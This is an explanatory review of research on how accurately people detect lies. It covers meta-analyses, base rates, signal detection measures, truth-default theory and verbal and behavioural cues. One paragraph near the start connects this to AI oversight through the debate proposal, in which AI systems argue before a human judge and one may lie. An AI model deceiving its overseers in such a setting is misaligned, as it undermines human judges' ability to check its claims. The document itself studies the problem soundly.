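# How well people detect lies, and whether questioning the speaker helps

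## What a lie-detection experiment measures

In psychology, lie detection is the task of judging whether a person is lying, usually from their words, voice and behaviour alone. Courts depend on it, and American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour and decide for themselves whom to believe, as Bond and DePaulo note in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Bond and DePaulo collected 206 reports of lie-detection experiments, the oldest from 1941, and found that people were right about 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

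Most of the people in those experiments watched or listened without influencing the questions, which is called passive observation. Since the 2000s, psychologists have also tried active questioning, in which an interviewer picks questions that liars and truth tellers should answer differently. They disagree about how much this helps and why it works when it does.

How well people detect lies, and whether questioning the speaker helps, matters to designers of AI oversight because people may soon have to judge claims from AI systems that know more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who knows less than either of them. The proposal is based on the assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

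### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. The speaker must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to someone else, and intend that person to believe it. A statement can therefore be a lie even if it is true or the listener doesn't believe it. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner under interrogation says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, sure that the man is somewhere else. The prisoner is lying, even though his comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

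A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it, as when someone sincerely but wrongly reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, where they compared newspaper fact-checks of politicians. A politician may believe something patently untrue, so a fact-checker can be right to mark a statement false even when the politician did not lie.

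The definition also excludes omissions, since keeping quiet is not a statement unless the parties have agreed beforehand that silence will stand for one. It excludes true statements meant to mislead, which philosophers call palters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him last night. Mary is trying to deceive John, but she has not lied because her answer is true.

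Deception is broader than lying. It includes any deliberate attempt to give someone a false belief, whether by lying, saying something true but misleading, staying silent or faking a limp. In 2000, though, the psychologist Aldert Vrij, whose work recurs throughout this field, defined lying about as broadly. Some philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive, a dispute that *Lying and Deception* covers.

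Neither dispute affects the experiments much, because the experimenter tells the liars to say something false and try to pass it off as true. But this instruction limits how widely the results apply. A person who can spot a flat false denial might still miss Mary's answer. Outside the laboratory, as Markowitz and colleagues note, false content also tends to be mixed with true content, whereas the experimenter labels each whole statement as either a lie or the truth.

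### The standard experiment

In a lie-detection experiment, people called senders make statements, some true and some false, and people called judges decide which are which. According to Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, the senders are typically college students, who lie by misstating their own attitudes or by distorting events that they saw or took part in. Some experiments use a mock crime, in which some senders commit, for example, a staged theft and then deny it, while others do something innocent and describe it truthfully. The researchers usually film the statements so that they can show them to judges and look for cues, which are features of behaviour or speech that differ on average between liars and truth tellers.

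In the typical study that Bond and DePaulo reviewed, 41 judges each saw 16 statements, each 52 seconds long and made by a different stranger. Of the 384 groups of judges in the review, 343 saw equal numbers of lies and truths, and only 33 judged speakers who were talking to them. More than half of the groups judged speakers who had no particular incentive to be convincing.

Psychologists still run the experiment in much the same form. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) filmed 14 people who each described two bad experiences, one real and one invented. The speakers were acquaintances of the research assistants, so the team could check that the real stories were true. Each of 246 judges then received four true and four false statements, each from a different speaker, as video, audio only or a transcript, and marked each one truthful or deceptive.

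In this design, the researchers know for certain who lied. After a real police interview, it may never be possible to establish that, in which case nobody can score the officer's judgement. But the experimental setting is artificial. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) relays the usual criticism that the judges do not know the senders, cannot question them and cannot check anything they say, and that the senders lie on instruction with little at stake.

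### Scoring a judge

The obvious score is accuracy, the share of all statements, true and false, that a judge classifies correctly. It depends partly on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. A hypothetical judge who catches 60% of lies and accepts 70% of truths would classify 650 of 1,000 statements correctly if half were lies, and 690 if a tenth were.

| | 500 lies, 500 truths | 100 lies, 900 truths |
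|---|---|---|
| Lies she catches | 300 | 60 |
| Lies she believes | 200 | 40 |
| Truths she believes | 350 | 630 |
| Truths she calls lies | 150 | 270 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 69% |
| Share of her accusations that are right | 67% | 18% |

Her skill is the same in both columns. Her accuracy is higher in the second because she judges truths better than lies, and more of the statements are now true. But her accusations become much less reliable, with 270 of the 330 made against honest people. A judge who believed everyone would score 90% on the second set and never catch a liar.

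Overall accuracy equals accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine, who worked out this general rule with Hee Sun Park, gives it in *Deception and Deception Detection*. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested it in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the proportion of honest statements, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it. An accuracy figure from an experiment with half lies is therefore a poor guide to accuracy where most people are honest most of the time, as Levine believes they are in everyday life.

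The effect becomes severe when liars are very rare. *Appendix I* to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers security screening of a workforce in which at most one person in 1,000 is a spy or a comparable threat. The polygraph records bodily responses, such as breathing and sweating, during questioning. Even on optimistic assumptions about the machine, it would flag hundreds of innocent employees for each spy it identified. With one liar in 1,000, the invented judge would wrongly accuse about 500 people for every liar she caught.

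She also leans slightly towards belief, calling 550 of the 1,000 statements in the balanced set true when only 500 are. Psychologists call this truth bias, the tendency to judge statements truthful more often than not, whether or not they are. Truth bias can make judges look skilled at recognising honesty. In the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues, judges were right about 59% of the truths but only 38% of the lies. They therefore believed 62% of the lies, slightly more than the 59% of truths they believed, so they could not tell the two apart. They were right more often about truths because they called about six in ten statements truthful.

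*Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes truth bias as changing the direction of a judge's errors without improving overall accuracy. That description is fair when half the statements are lies, but when lies are rare, a trusting judge scores higher because most statements are true.

Researchers therefore want a measure of how well a judge separates lies from truths that isn't affected by the judge's leaning towards one answer. This ability is called discrimination, and researchers usually measure it with d′ (read "d-prime"). The measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists first used for problems such as hearing a faint tone against noise. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list lie detection among the theory's later uses.

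In signal detection theory, each statement seems more or less suspicious to the judge, who calls it a lie if its suspiciousness exceeds a cut-off. Lies seem more suspicious than truths on average, but the two overlap because some honest people look shifty and some liars seem sincere. Lowering the cut-off catches more liars but also condemns more honest people. A judge can catch more liars while accusing fewer honest people only if the gap in suspiciousness between the average lie and the average truth is wider. That gap is called d′ and is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely values scatter around their average.

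Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, so researchers work back from the judge's answers. This is where z comes in. The function z takes a proportion and returns a position on the bell curve, as a number of standard deviations above or below the middle. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) is 0. A proportion above one half gives a positive number and a proportion below it a negative one. The invented judge calls 60% of lies lies, and z(0.60) is 0.253, so the average lie sits about a quarter of a standard deviation above her cut-off. She also calls 30% of truths lies. Since z(0.30) is −0.524, the average truth sits about half a standard deviation below the cut-off. The distance between them is

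d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.30) = 0.253 + 0.524 ≈ 0.78.

A d′ of zero would mean no separation between lies and truths. If she becomes more trusting and raises her cut-off until she accuses only 10% of honest speakers, she will catch about 31% of lies with the same d′. Her accuracy drops to 60% on the balanced set and rises to 84% on the set in which a tenth of the statements are lies, although her ability to distinguish lies from truths has not changed.

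Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is free of bias only if judges' suspicion follows a bell curve for both lies and truths, with the same spread in each. Researchers can check this only if judges give graded ratings rather than simple lie-or-truth answers. In the passive experiments, the choice between d′ and percentage correct made little practical difference. Across the 207 groups for which Bond and DePaulo could calculate both, the two measures had a correlation of 0.988. This is some reassurance about older studies that report only percentages, but it does not justify comparing percentages between experiments with different base rates.

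### Three ways a lie comes out

A judge can go by how the speaker behaves, such as where they look, whether their hands fidget, and how high their voice is. A judge can also go by what the speaker says, judging how detailed and coherent the story is and whether it contradicts itself. The third way is to check the story against outside evidence. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* lists documents, phone taps, security cameras and GPS records as examples, and notes that there may be no such evidence in cases of abuse within a family, which leaves an interviewer with only the interview.

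The last two routes often overlap. People can check a specific claim, and if independent evidence contradicts it, that is a statement-evidence inconsistency. *Verbal Lie Detection* favours studying speech over behaviour partly because a contradicted fact, unlike a nervous manner, can be conclusive evidence in court.

Outside the laboratory, people seem to discover most lies by the third route. In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked people to remember a lie someone had told them and how they had found it out. According to figures reported by Junger and colleagues, information from third parties accounted for 32% of the discoveries, physical evidence for 18% and unprompted confessions for 8%, while others involved various combinations. People caught only about 15% of the lies at the time they were told, and about 40% took more than a week to surface. Because these are memories of lies that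 were eventually discovered, they cannot show what share of all lies an alert listener might have caught on the spot. They do suggest that the standard experiment leaves out much of how people detect lies, since a judge watching a 52-second clip cannot call a witness or check a receipt. An interviewer may have such evidence and can also choose when to mention it.

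## Experiments in which people judge without asking questions

Bond and DePaulo based their average accuracy of 54% on 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. They included only adults judging strangers in real time, and left out studies in which researchers trained the judges, told them what to pay attention to or gave them a polygraph record. The judges correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so they believed more than half of the lies.

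Few studies found accuracy far from the average. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave lie-or-truth answers, the middle half scored between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but scores varied most in studies with few judgments, where chance has the largest effect. The study with the most judgments, from 1986, collected 10,304 from 161 people, who were right 54.3% of the time. After allowing for chance differences between samples of judges, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points. They think random variation best explains occasional reports of 70% accuracy.

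Studies differed more in how suspicious their judges were. Where judges caught more of the lies, they usually also disbelieved more of the truths.

### How small the ability is

The average rates can be turned into d′, the measure of discrimination that leaves out a judge's leaning. The judges called 47% of lies lies, and they also called 39% of truths lies. Since z(0.47) is −0.075 and z(0.39) is −0.279,

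d′ = −0.075 + 0.279 ≈ 0.20.

The average lie therefore seemed only a fifth of a standard deviation more suspicious than the average truth. If someone picked one lie and one truth at random, the lie would seem more suspicious about 56% of the time.

Bond and DePaulo give a slightly higher mean d′ of 0.24. They calculated d′ for each of 207 groups and then averaged the results, whereas the calculation above averages the rates first. Averaging the rates first mixes trusting groups with suspicious ones, which tends to lower d′.

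They also report a d, without the prime, of about 0.40, which is about twice d′ and has a different denominator. For lie-or-truth answers, d is the percentage of truths believed minus the percentage of lies believed, divided by the standard deviation of those percentages across judges. By contrast, d′ compares the gap with how much individual statements differ in apparent suspiciousness. A judge's percentage is an average over many statements, so it varies less than the statements do. If every judge saw four times as many statements, the chance differences between judges would halve and d would rise, even though no judge had become better at spotting lies.

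The d of 0.40 shows that the small advantage over guessing is real. Bond and DePaulo point out that this effect is larger than about 60% of those social psychologists study. Even so, a judge has very little basis for deciding whether one particular stranger is lying.

The average judge correctly identifies 61% of true statements and 47% of lies, so overall accuracy depends on how many of the statements are lies. It is about 60% if a tenth are lies (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%) and about 48% if nine tenths are.

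| | 10% lies | 50% lies | 90% lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the average judge | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Accuracy of believing everyone | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of the average judge's accusations that are right | 12% | 55% | 92% |

When 10% of statements are lies, the average judge's accusations are right 12% of the time, compared with 10% for random accusations.

Levine and Serota's *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data. It focuses on truth bias, on the gap between accuracy on truths and on lies, and on the implications of nearly every experiment using statements of which half are lies. It treats the 54% average accuracy as partly a product of that design.

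The figures for 10% and 90% lies assume that judges are equally trusting in both settings. Bond and DePaulo make the same assumption in their own estimates but doubt that it holds, because people have some idea of where lying is common. Whether judges adjust their trust accordingly is a central disagreement between the two main theories of truth bias.

### Why judges lean towards belief

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally presume a statement is true, without asking themselves whether it is, until something makes them suspicious. According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, an article on deception and autism, a strong enough trigger, such as several apparent signs of lying, arouses suspicion, and the listener then examines the statement. If the evidence passes a further threshold, the listener concludes that the statement is a lie. Otherwise the listener goes back to believing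 it.

Levine thinks this default serves people well. Most people lie rarely and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so belief is usually correct, and conversation would be slow if everyone checked everything. People are occasionally fooled as a result. Levine originally saw truth bias as lazy thinking, but changed his mind over the years. In his first experiment, published in 1990, he and Steven McCornack tried to make some judges suspicious, but even the highly suspicious ones leaned towards belief. Levine reports that he has never seen a leaning towards disbelief in his own data.

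Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* (short for "adaptive lie detector") that judges do not believe by default, but combine evidence about the particular statement, such as its level of detail, with what they know about the situation, such as that salespeople often lie. The weaker the evidence about the statement, the more they rely on the situation. A typical experiment provides hardly any useful evidence about the statement, so judges rely on their experience that most people are honest. By the same reasoning, judges who expect a speaker to lie should lean towards disbelief.

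Street cites experiments in which people leaned towards disbelief as quickly and easily as others leaned towards belief. This would be surprising if people had to overcome a default of belief before they could disbelieve. Street also objects that truth-default theory leaves its list of triggers open, so anything that leads a judge to say "lie" can be counted as a trigger afterwards. This makes the theory hard to refute.

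The complaint is partly justified, but truth-default theory does make one exact prediction, the straight-line rise in accuracy that Levine and colleagues found in their experiments on base rates. That pattern suggests that the judges' leaning stayed roughly constant. It doesn't rule out Street's account, because judges can only adapt to a rate of lying they can notice. Levine and Street later compared the two theories in a joint article, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

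The theories agree more about accuracy than about bias. Both imply that people will do badly with weak evidence and can do well with strong evidence. Street describes a 2013 experiment by Bond, Howard and colleagues in which knowing the motive behind a statement revealed whether it was a lie, and judges were almost perfectly accurate. In 2010 work he also describes, Blair, Levine and Shaw gave judges background on a crime, such as where it happened and what the thief took. This helped them detect lies about the crime, but only if the researchers encouraged them to use it. The judges didn't have to ask a question or read anyone's face in either case.

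### Sound, preparation and stakes

Judges in Bond and DePaulo's review did worst when they could see but not hear the speaker. They judged 50.5% of messages correctly with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with both. In the 50 studies that compared media directly, they also did worse with silent video than with a written transcript. Adding the picture to the sound made no reliable difference to accuracy.

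The reviewers' explanation is that people have a mainly visual stereotype of a liar, as someone who fidgets and avoids eye contact, and that silent video leaves them little else to use. Judges clearly do worse without the words, but the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues gives little support to some psychologists' conclusion that they would do better without the picture. Accuracy on lies was 39% with a transcript, 39% with sound alone and 37% with full video, and the differences were not statistically significant.

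In 15 studies that varied whether speakers had time to prepare, judges separated lies from truths slightly better when the speakers were unprepared, by 0.14 standard deviations. This advantage did not appear when Bond and DePaulo compared raw accuracy across the whole literature. Familiarity with the speaker helped somewhat more. In 21 direct comparisons, judges who had already seen the speaker scored 55.9%, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not.

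Critics object that laboratory liars have too little at stake. If so, real lies might be much easier to spot, since a murder suspect has more reason to be nervous than a student misstating an opinion. DePaulo had also proposed that people who badly want to be believed undermine themselves by trying too hard.

Twenty studies varied the speaker's motivation, for example by adding an incentive to be convincing. In these studies, judges separated lies from truths better when the speakers were motivated, by 0.17 standard deviations. Across the whole literature, however, accuracy was similar for unmotivated speakers (53.4%) and motivated ones (53.9%). After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the figures were 53.4% and 53.3%.

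Motivation had a clearer effect on how honest people seemed. Judges classified 57% of statements by unmotivated speakers as true, but only 53% of those by motivated speakers. With silent video, the figures were 54% and 47%. Bond and DePaulo think that a person afraid of being disbelieved starts to resemble the stereotype of a liar, even when telling the truth. High stakes would make lies easier to detect only if they unsettled liars more than honest people, but an innocent suspect also has a lot to lose.

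The 47% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always lean towards belief. Levine could reply that visible nervousness triggers suspicion, but Street objects to this kind of flexibility.

Researchers cannot ethically threaten volunteers with prison, so experiments on motivation cannot show how well people detect lies when the stakes are highest. Researchers have therefore also studied murderers' lies and lies in criminal interrogations. Bond and DePaulo say that accuracy on high-stakes lies is within a few points of 50%, as it is on other lies. Higher stakes may help judges a little, but the review contains no evidence that they turn poor lie detectors into good ones.

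### Professionals and gifted judges

Most of the people judging statements in the experiments were students, but professionals did about as well. Bond and DePaulo's review included 2,842 people with relevant occupations, among them police officers, judges, customs officials, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies, professionals and others judged the same statements. The professionals did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

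In comparisons across studies, the professionals scored 54.5% and everyone else 53.3%. Most of that gap disappeared when the reviewers adjusted for differences between the studies. The professionals were more suspicious, believing 52% of statements compared with 56% for the others. That is still a slight lean towards belief, whereas Street cites research in which police officers expected most people to lie to them and leaned towards disbelief.

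This comparison may miss what professionals are good at. Detectives may be skilled at getting suspects to say things that can be checked, but they can't do this while watching someone else's recording. Levine holds a similar view, and experiments with questioning test it directly. Years of practice do not seem to measurably improve how well people judge a stranger's manner and words from a short clip.

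The average does not rule out a few exceptionally good judges. Some people in these experiments get very high scores, but a few would do so by luck. If 1,000 people each judged 16 statements by guessing, about 11 would get at least 13 right. *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), a second meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, covered 247 samples and corrected the spread in judges' scores for chance. After this correction, the standard deviation in judges' ability to detect lies was less than one percentage point. The best scores were no higher than luck would produce among so many judges.

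People differed much more in how readily they believed others than in how accurately they detected lies. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* likewise reports that, in research on trust, more trusting people have a stronger truth bias but are no more or less accurate.

Some people seem honest whether or not they are lying, and others arouse suspicion when telling the truth. In the 2008 analysis, how honest a speaker generally seemed influenced the verdict more than any other difference between individuals, including the judge's ability to detect lies. Levine and colleagues later traced this appearance of honesty to a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions, which had little to do with actual honesty.

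Levine suggests that accuracy is slightly above 50% because a small proportion of people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie well enough that judges can only guess. For example, if judges caught every one of the worst 16% of liars and guessed about everybody else, they would classify 58% of lies and 50% of truths correctly, for an overall accuracy of 54%. A truth bias would then raise accuracy on truths and lower it on lies, as in the actual results. This arithmetic only shows that the explanation is possible, since a slight weakness shared by all liars could produce the same average.

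### Training, and judging by a single cue

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (2014), by Hauch, Sporer, Michael and Meissner, combined 30 studies and found that trained judges were more accurate than untrained ones by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 11 studies that reported truths and lies separately, training improved accuracy on lies but barely changed accuracy on truths. Training therefore did more than make people suspicious, since suspicion alone would have made them worse at recognising truths. Lessons about the content of speech helped most, while lessons about body language had almost no effect.

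Judges can also fail to learn the cue. *Veracity Judgments Based on Complications* tested training judges to notice complications, which are events that make a story less straightforward, such as a missed train. Truth tellers tend to mention more of them than liars do. In a practice test, trained judges identified complications with 67% accuracy. But in the main test, they found only 29% of the complications in the transcripts and often highlighted details that weren't complications. They were no better than untrained judges at telling lies from truths. The experiment is weak evidence about whether complications are a useful cue, because the judges missed most of them.

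A simpler approach is to give judges one easy cue and tell them to ignore everything else. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) chose the amount of detail, because truth tellers usually give more of it. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), judges were told to consider only how much the speaker said about people, places and times. The team ran nine studies with handwritten statements, transcripts, filmed interviews and live interviews. Judges who could use any cue did no better than guessing. Verschuere and colleagues found that judges who used detail alone consistently did better.

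Two of the studies help to check whether the improvement came simply from paying attention to speech. They compared judges using detail alone with judges using detail and three other features of the speaker's account, such as expressed emotion and admitted gaps in memory. Zickfeld and Elbæk report in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* that in the eighth study, judges using only detail scored 58.9% and those using four cues scored 54.3%. In the ninth, where judges using only detail also had an explicit rule for turning their impression into a verdict, the scores were 66.4% and 59.1%.

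The eighth study provides fairly weak evidence that one cue is better than four. Its Bayes factor, which measures how much better the results fit a real difference than no difference, was 2.45. In the ninth study it was 7.95, which is more convincing, but the decision rule may explain part of that result. A judge who notices that a story has little detail still has to decide how little suggests a lie, and an honest person may simply not talk much.

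Some researchers doubt that the method is practical. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* calls the total amount of detail unsuitable for detecting lies, even though it seems to be the most informative verbal cue. Researchers usually measure it by transcribing an interview and counting each new piece of information, but a border official has to decide on the spot, and many police forces lack the time and staff to transcribe everything. But Verschuere and colleagues included live interviews, so a judge can make some use of detail without a transcript. The harder problem may be that a liar who knows the rule can add detail.

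The best scores from the single-cue studies are close to the roughly 70% that *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives for structured methods. Those methods also include coded checklists and special interviewing techniques, so the figure does not show how well people can detect lies by watching or reading alone.

People are unlikely to arrive at the detail rule by themselves. Before showing judges any statements, Bogaard and colleagues asked them whether liars show each of 17 features of speech more often, less often or as often as truth tellers. For amount of detail, 35% said less, 37% said more and 27% said there was no difference. The average judge's answers agreed with the research on only about five and a half of the 17 features. Ten of the features do distinguish lies from truths, and the judges as a group were right about only two of those, coherence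 and contradictions. They had others backwards, such as correcting oneself midway through a story, which most thought was a sign of lying but research links to truthfulness.

The study's title says that beliefs about cues "are associated with truth detection", but the association is very weak. Judges with more accurate beliefs gave true stories slightly higher credibility ratings. The correlation was 0.136, so beliefs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in those ratings. When judges had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", the correlation between accurate beliefs and accuracy on true stories was 0.119, which was not statistically significant. Neither measure showed any sign of a link for lies. The judges answered the questions about cues first, which may have drawn their attention to features they would otherwise have ignored.

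These results are compatible with the single-cue studies, because people can know that a cue is useful without relying on it alone. But they cast doubt on the old explanation that people fail to detect lies mainly because they believe in the wrong signs. Street rejects that explanation, citing Hartwig and Bond's finding that judges rely on better cues than the ones they name when asked. He thinks accuracy is low because even the better cues differ only slightly between liars and truth tellers.

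## Measurements of what liars do differently

Judges can detect a stranger's lies from manner and words only if liars behave or speak differently from honest people. Researchers measure these differences by counting or rating features of recorded statements, such as the amount of detail or the pitch of the voice.

### What the cue studies found

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Malone and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues. Many cues had only a weak link to lying or no clear link. On average, liars were less forthcoming than truth tellers, told less convincing stories, seemed tenser and made a worse impression. Their stories had fewer ordinary imperfections and fewer unusual details. Cues were more pronounced when speakers were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money.

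Hartwig and Bond later converted these data into correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. The correlation between lying and amount of detail was −0.20, based on 883 people, so liars gave somewhat less detail. The correlation for eye contact was 0.00, based on 1,491 people. The correlations for smiling and touching oneself were also zero.

A correlation of 0.20 helps a judge only a little. Suppose half of the speakers are lying, and the amount of detail follows a bell curve among both liars and truth tellers. A judge who used detail alone, with the best possible cut-off, would be right about 58% of the time. In one of the experiments where Verschuere and colleagues told human judges to consider only detail, the judges were right 58.9% of the time.

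Even these small differences may be exaggerated. Suppose liars differ from truth tellers on some cue by a fifth of a standard deviation, and many research teams each compare 20 liars with 20 truth tellers. In a study that small, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.64 standard deviations. Fewer than one team in ten would find a difference that large. If journals printed only those teams' results, readers would see an effect at least three times its true size.

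In 2019 the psychologist Timothy Luke examined the published estimates and ran computer simulations of how such a literature develops. He found that slight publication bias, small studies and few estimates per cue could together produce much of the record, including the unusually large effects of some cues that other researchers had recommended for practical use. Luke concluded that the existing studies cannot show whether any given cue is real. Some of the evidence is certainly thin, such as the finding that liars seem to be thinking hard, which comes from eight people.

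Luke's argument leaves open that some cues may be real. Amount of detail has more support than most cues, since it was measured in 24 samples of speakers and has since helped judges in new experiments. The negative findings also largely stand, because publication bias usually inflates effects rather than hiding them. If liars avoided eye contact enough to help people detect lies, 32 samples should have shown it.

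### Wrong cues or weak cues

Street attributes judges' low accuracy to weak cues rather than to mistaken beliefs about cues. If that is right, teaching judges better cues will help little, and an interviewer would have to make liars show stronger cues to improve accuracy.

Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations in 2011 with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge something they cannot observe directly, as when a doctor estimates from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. Researchers use it to measure how strongly each sign is connected with the truth, how strongly it influences the judge, and how well the two patterns match.

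Hartwig and Bond began by working out which features influenced judges, using 66 cues and 153 samples of speakers rather than relying on what judges said about their methods. In a survey of 58 countries, people in 51 of them named avoiding eye contact more often than any other sign of lying. But eye contact correlated only weakly with judges' verdicts. Speakers were much more likely to seem deceptive if they appeared incompetent, contradicted themselves or told an implausible story.

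| Feature of the speaker | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Seeming nervous | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

A second meta-analysis, by Hartwig and Bond, compared how strongly each of 57 cues correlated with lying and with judges' verdicts. Cues more strongly linked to lying also tended to be more strongly linked to verdicts (r = 0.59). Judges' main error was to treat weak signs as strong ones. The average cue had a correlation of 0.25 with verdicts but only 0.09 with lying. Hartwig and Bond found no case in which judges mistook a real sign of honesty for a sign of lying.

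Those figures for lying and for verdicts came largely from different experiments. A third meta-analysis therefore used only the 25 samples in which researchers had measured both. The match was closer in those samples, at 0.72.

The fourth meta-analysis considered several cues at once. Under the lens model, accuracy is the product of three numbers:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

Judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.21 with the truth. A formula that combined several cues had a correlation of 0.36 with who was actually lying, and a similar formula had a correlation of 0.63 with whom the judges suspected. The two formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.93, which measures how well judges' use of cues matched the cues' real value.

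If judges gave every cue the right relative weight, the 0.93 would become 1 and their accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. In other fields where psychologists have used the lens model, such as medical and personnel judgments, cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lies that well, the same judges' accuracy would be 0.47. These results support the explanation that judges do poorly because the cues are weak.

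Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 rather than measuring it, by dividing 0.21 by the product of the other two numbers. This assumes that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the cues in the formulas. When Hartwig and Bond relaxed the assumption, using typical values from other fields, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges may therefore have more to learn about cues than the equation implies. But even with a match of 0.73, learning to weigh the cues perfectly would raise their accuracy only to about 0.27.

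### Combining the cues

Several weak cues might still add up to a strong one. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) reviewed studies in which researchers fitted a formula to two or more cues and used it to sort lies from truths. In this method, called statistical classification, the formula makes the final decision instead of a human judge. Across 144 samples of speakers and 26,866 messages, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.52 with the truth.

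That figure is too high, because the researchers fitted each formula to statements they already knew to be true or false, and a formula fitted this way can always match coincidences in the data. Suppose 64 people, the average sample size in the review, each make one statement, and a researcher scores ten features that have nothing to do with lying. The best-fitting formula would typically still have a correlation of about 0.4 with who lied, but it would do no better than chance on another 64 people.

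Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 if researchers applied the formulas to new statements. This corresponds to an accuracy of 67.86%, or a gap of 0.93 standard deviations between the average lie and the average truth. For human judges, the comparable gap in suspiciousness (d′) is only about 0.2. Speech and behaviour therefore seem to contain more information about lying than people use.

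But the comparison is too favorable to the formulas. Hartwig and Bond calculated the 67.86% from averages across the studies, without testing each formula on new speakers. They also point out that a researcher can fit a formula only when many people have lied and told the truth in similar circumstances and the researcher knows which statements were lies. A judge who meets one stranger has no such examples.

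*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites a related criticism from Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019) that psychologists and legal researchers had commonly tested their methods on the same statements they used to develop them, which inflates accuracy. This affects checklists that people fill in by hand as well as computer formulas, because someone still has to choose the score above which a statement counts as true.

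Accuracy can fall a lot when cues are tested on new cases. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues studied murderers who make deceptive public appeals, and could predict truthfulness with 90% accuracy from a combination of a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess". The combination failed when ten Brinke later tested it on new cases, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

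The 2014 review also tested whether strong motivation makes lies easier to detect. In the 16 samples with highly motivated speakers, most of whom were covering up a crime, the formulas' correlation with the truth was 0.55, compared with 0.54 when speakers had no special motivation. This seems to conflict with the stronger cues that DePaulo and colleagues found in motivated liars. Hartwig and Bond suggest that pressure affects honest speakers much as it affects liars. Sixteen samples are too few to rule out a modest effect of motivation.

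Lies were also equally detectable whether people spoke without interruption or answered an interviewer, with a correlation of 0.52 in both cases. But Hartwig and Bond could not separate ordinary interviews from those designed to expose liars, so the result shows only that an interview alone does not make lies easier to detect.

### Is lying harder work?

Many of the cues on the traditional list are signs of nerves, but psychologists have also looked for signs of mental effort. Sánchez, Masip and Gómez-Ariza (2020), in *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, explain that a liar has to keep the truth in mind, hold it back and make up something else, while watching the listener's reaction and trying to appear honest. If this takes effort, lies should take longer to produce than truths.

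Researchers can test this by timing short answers. Sánchez and colleagues had students read general-knowledge statements on a screen and indicate whether each was true, telling them when to answer honestly and when to lie. Suchotzki and colleagues reviewed this kind of research in 2017 and concluded that "lying takes time". *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* treats this finding as well established.

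*Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying* (2018), a meta-analysis by Verschuere and colleagues, combined 21 studies, 11 of them unpublished, with 792 participants in total. People were slower to lie than to tell the truth by 1.45 standard deviations, a much bigger gap than for most cues in ordinary statements.

The meta-analysis mainly tested whether a second task would widen this gap in response times. If lying already uses up much of a person's attention, an extra task, or cognitive load, should slow lies more than truths. Some interviewing techniques depend on the same reasoning. The gap was 1.28 standard deviations under load, and a direct comparison showed a small but significant decrease. Load slowed the truths, probably in part because honest answers are normally quick and come to mind without effort, and a second task takes away some of that advantage.

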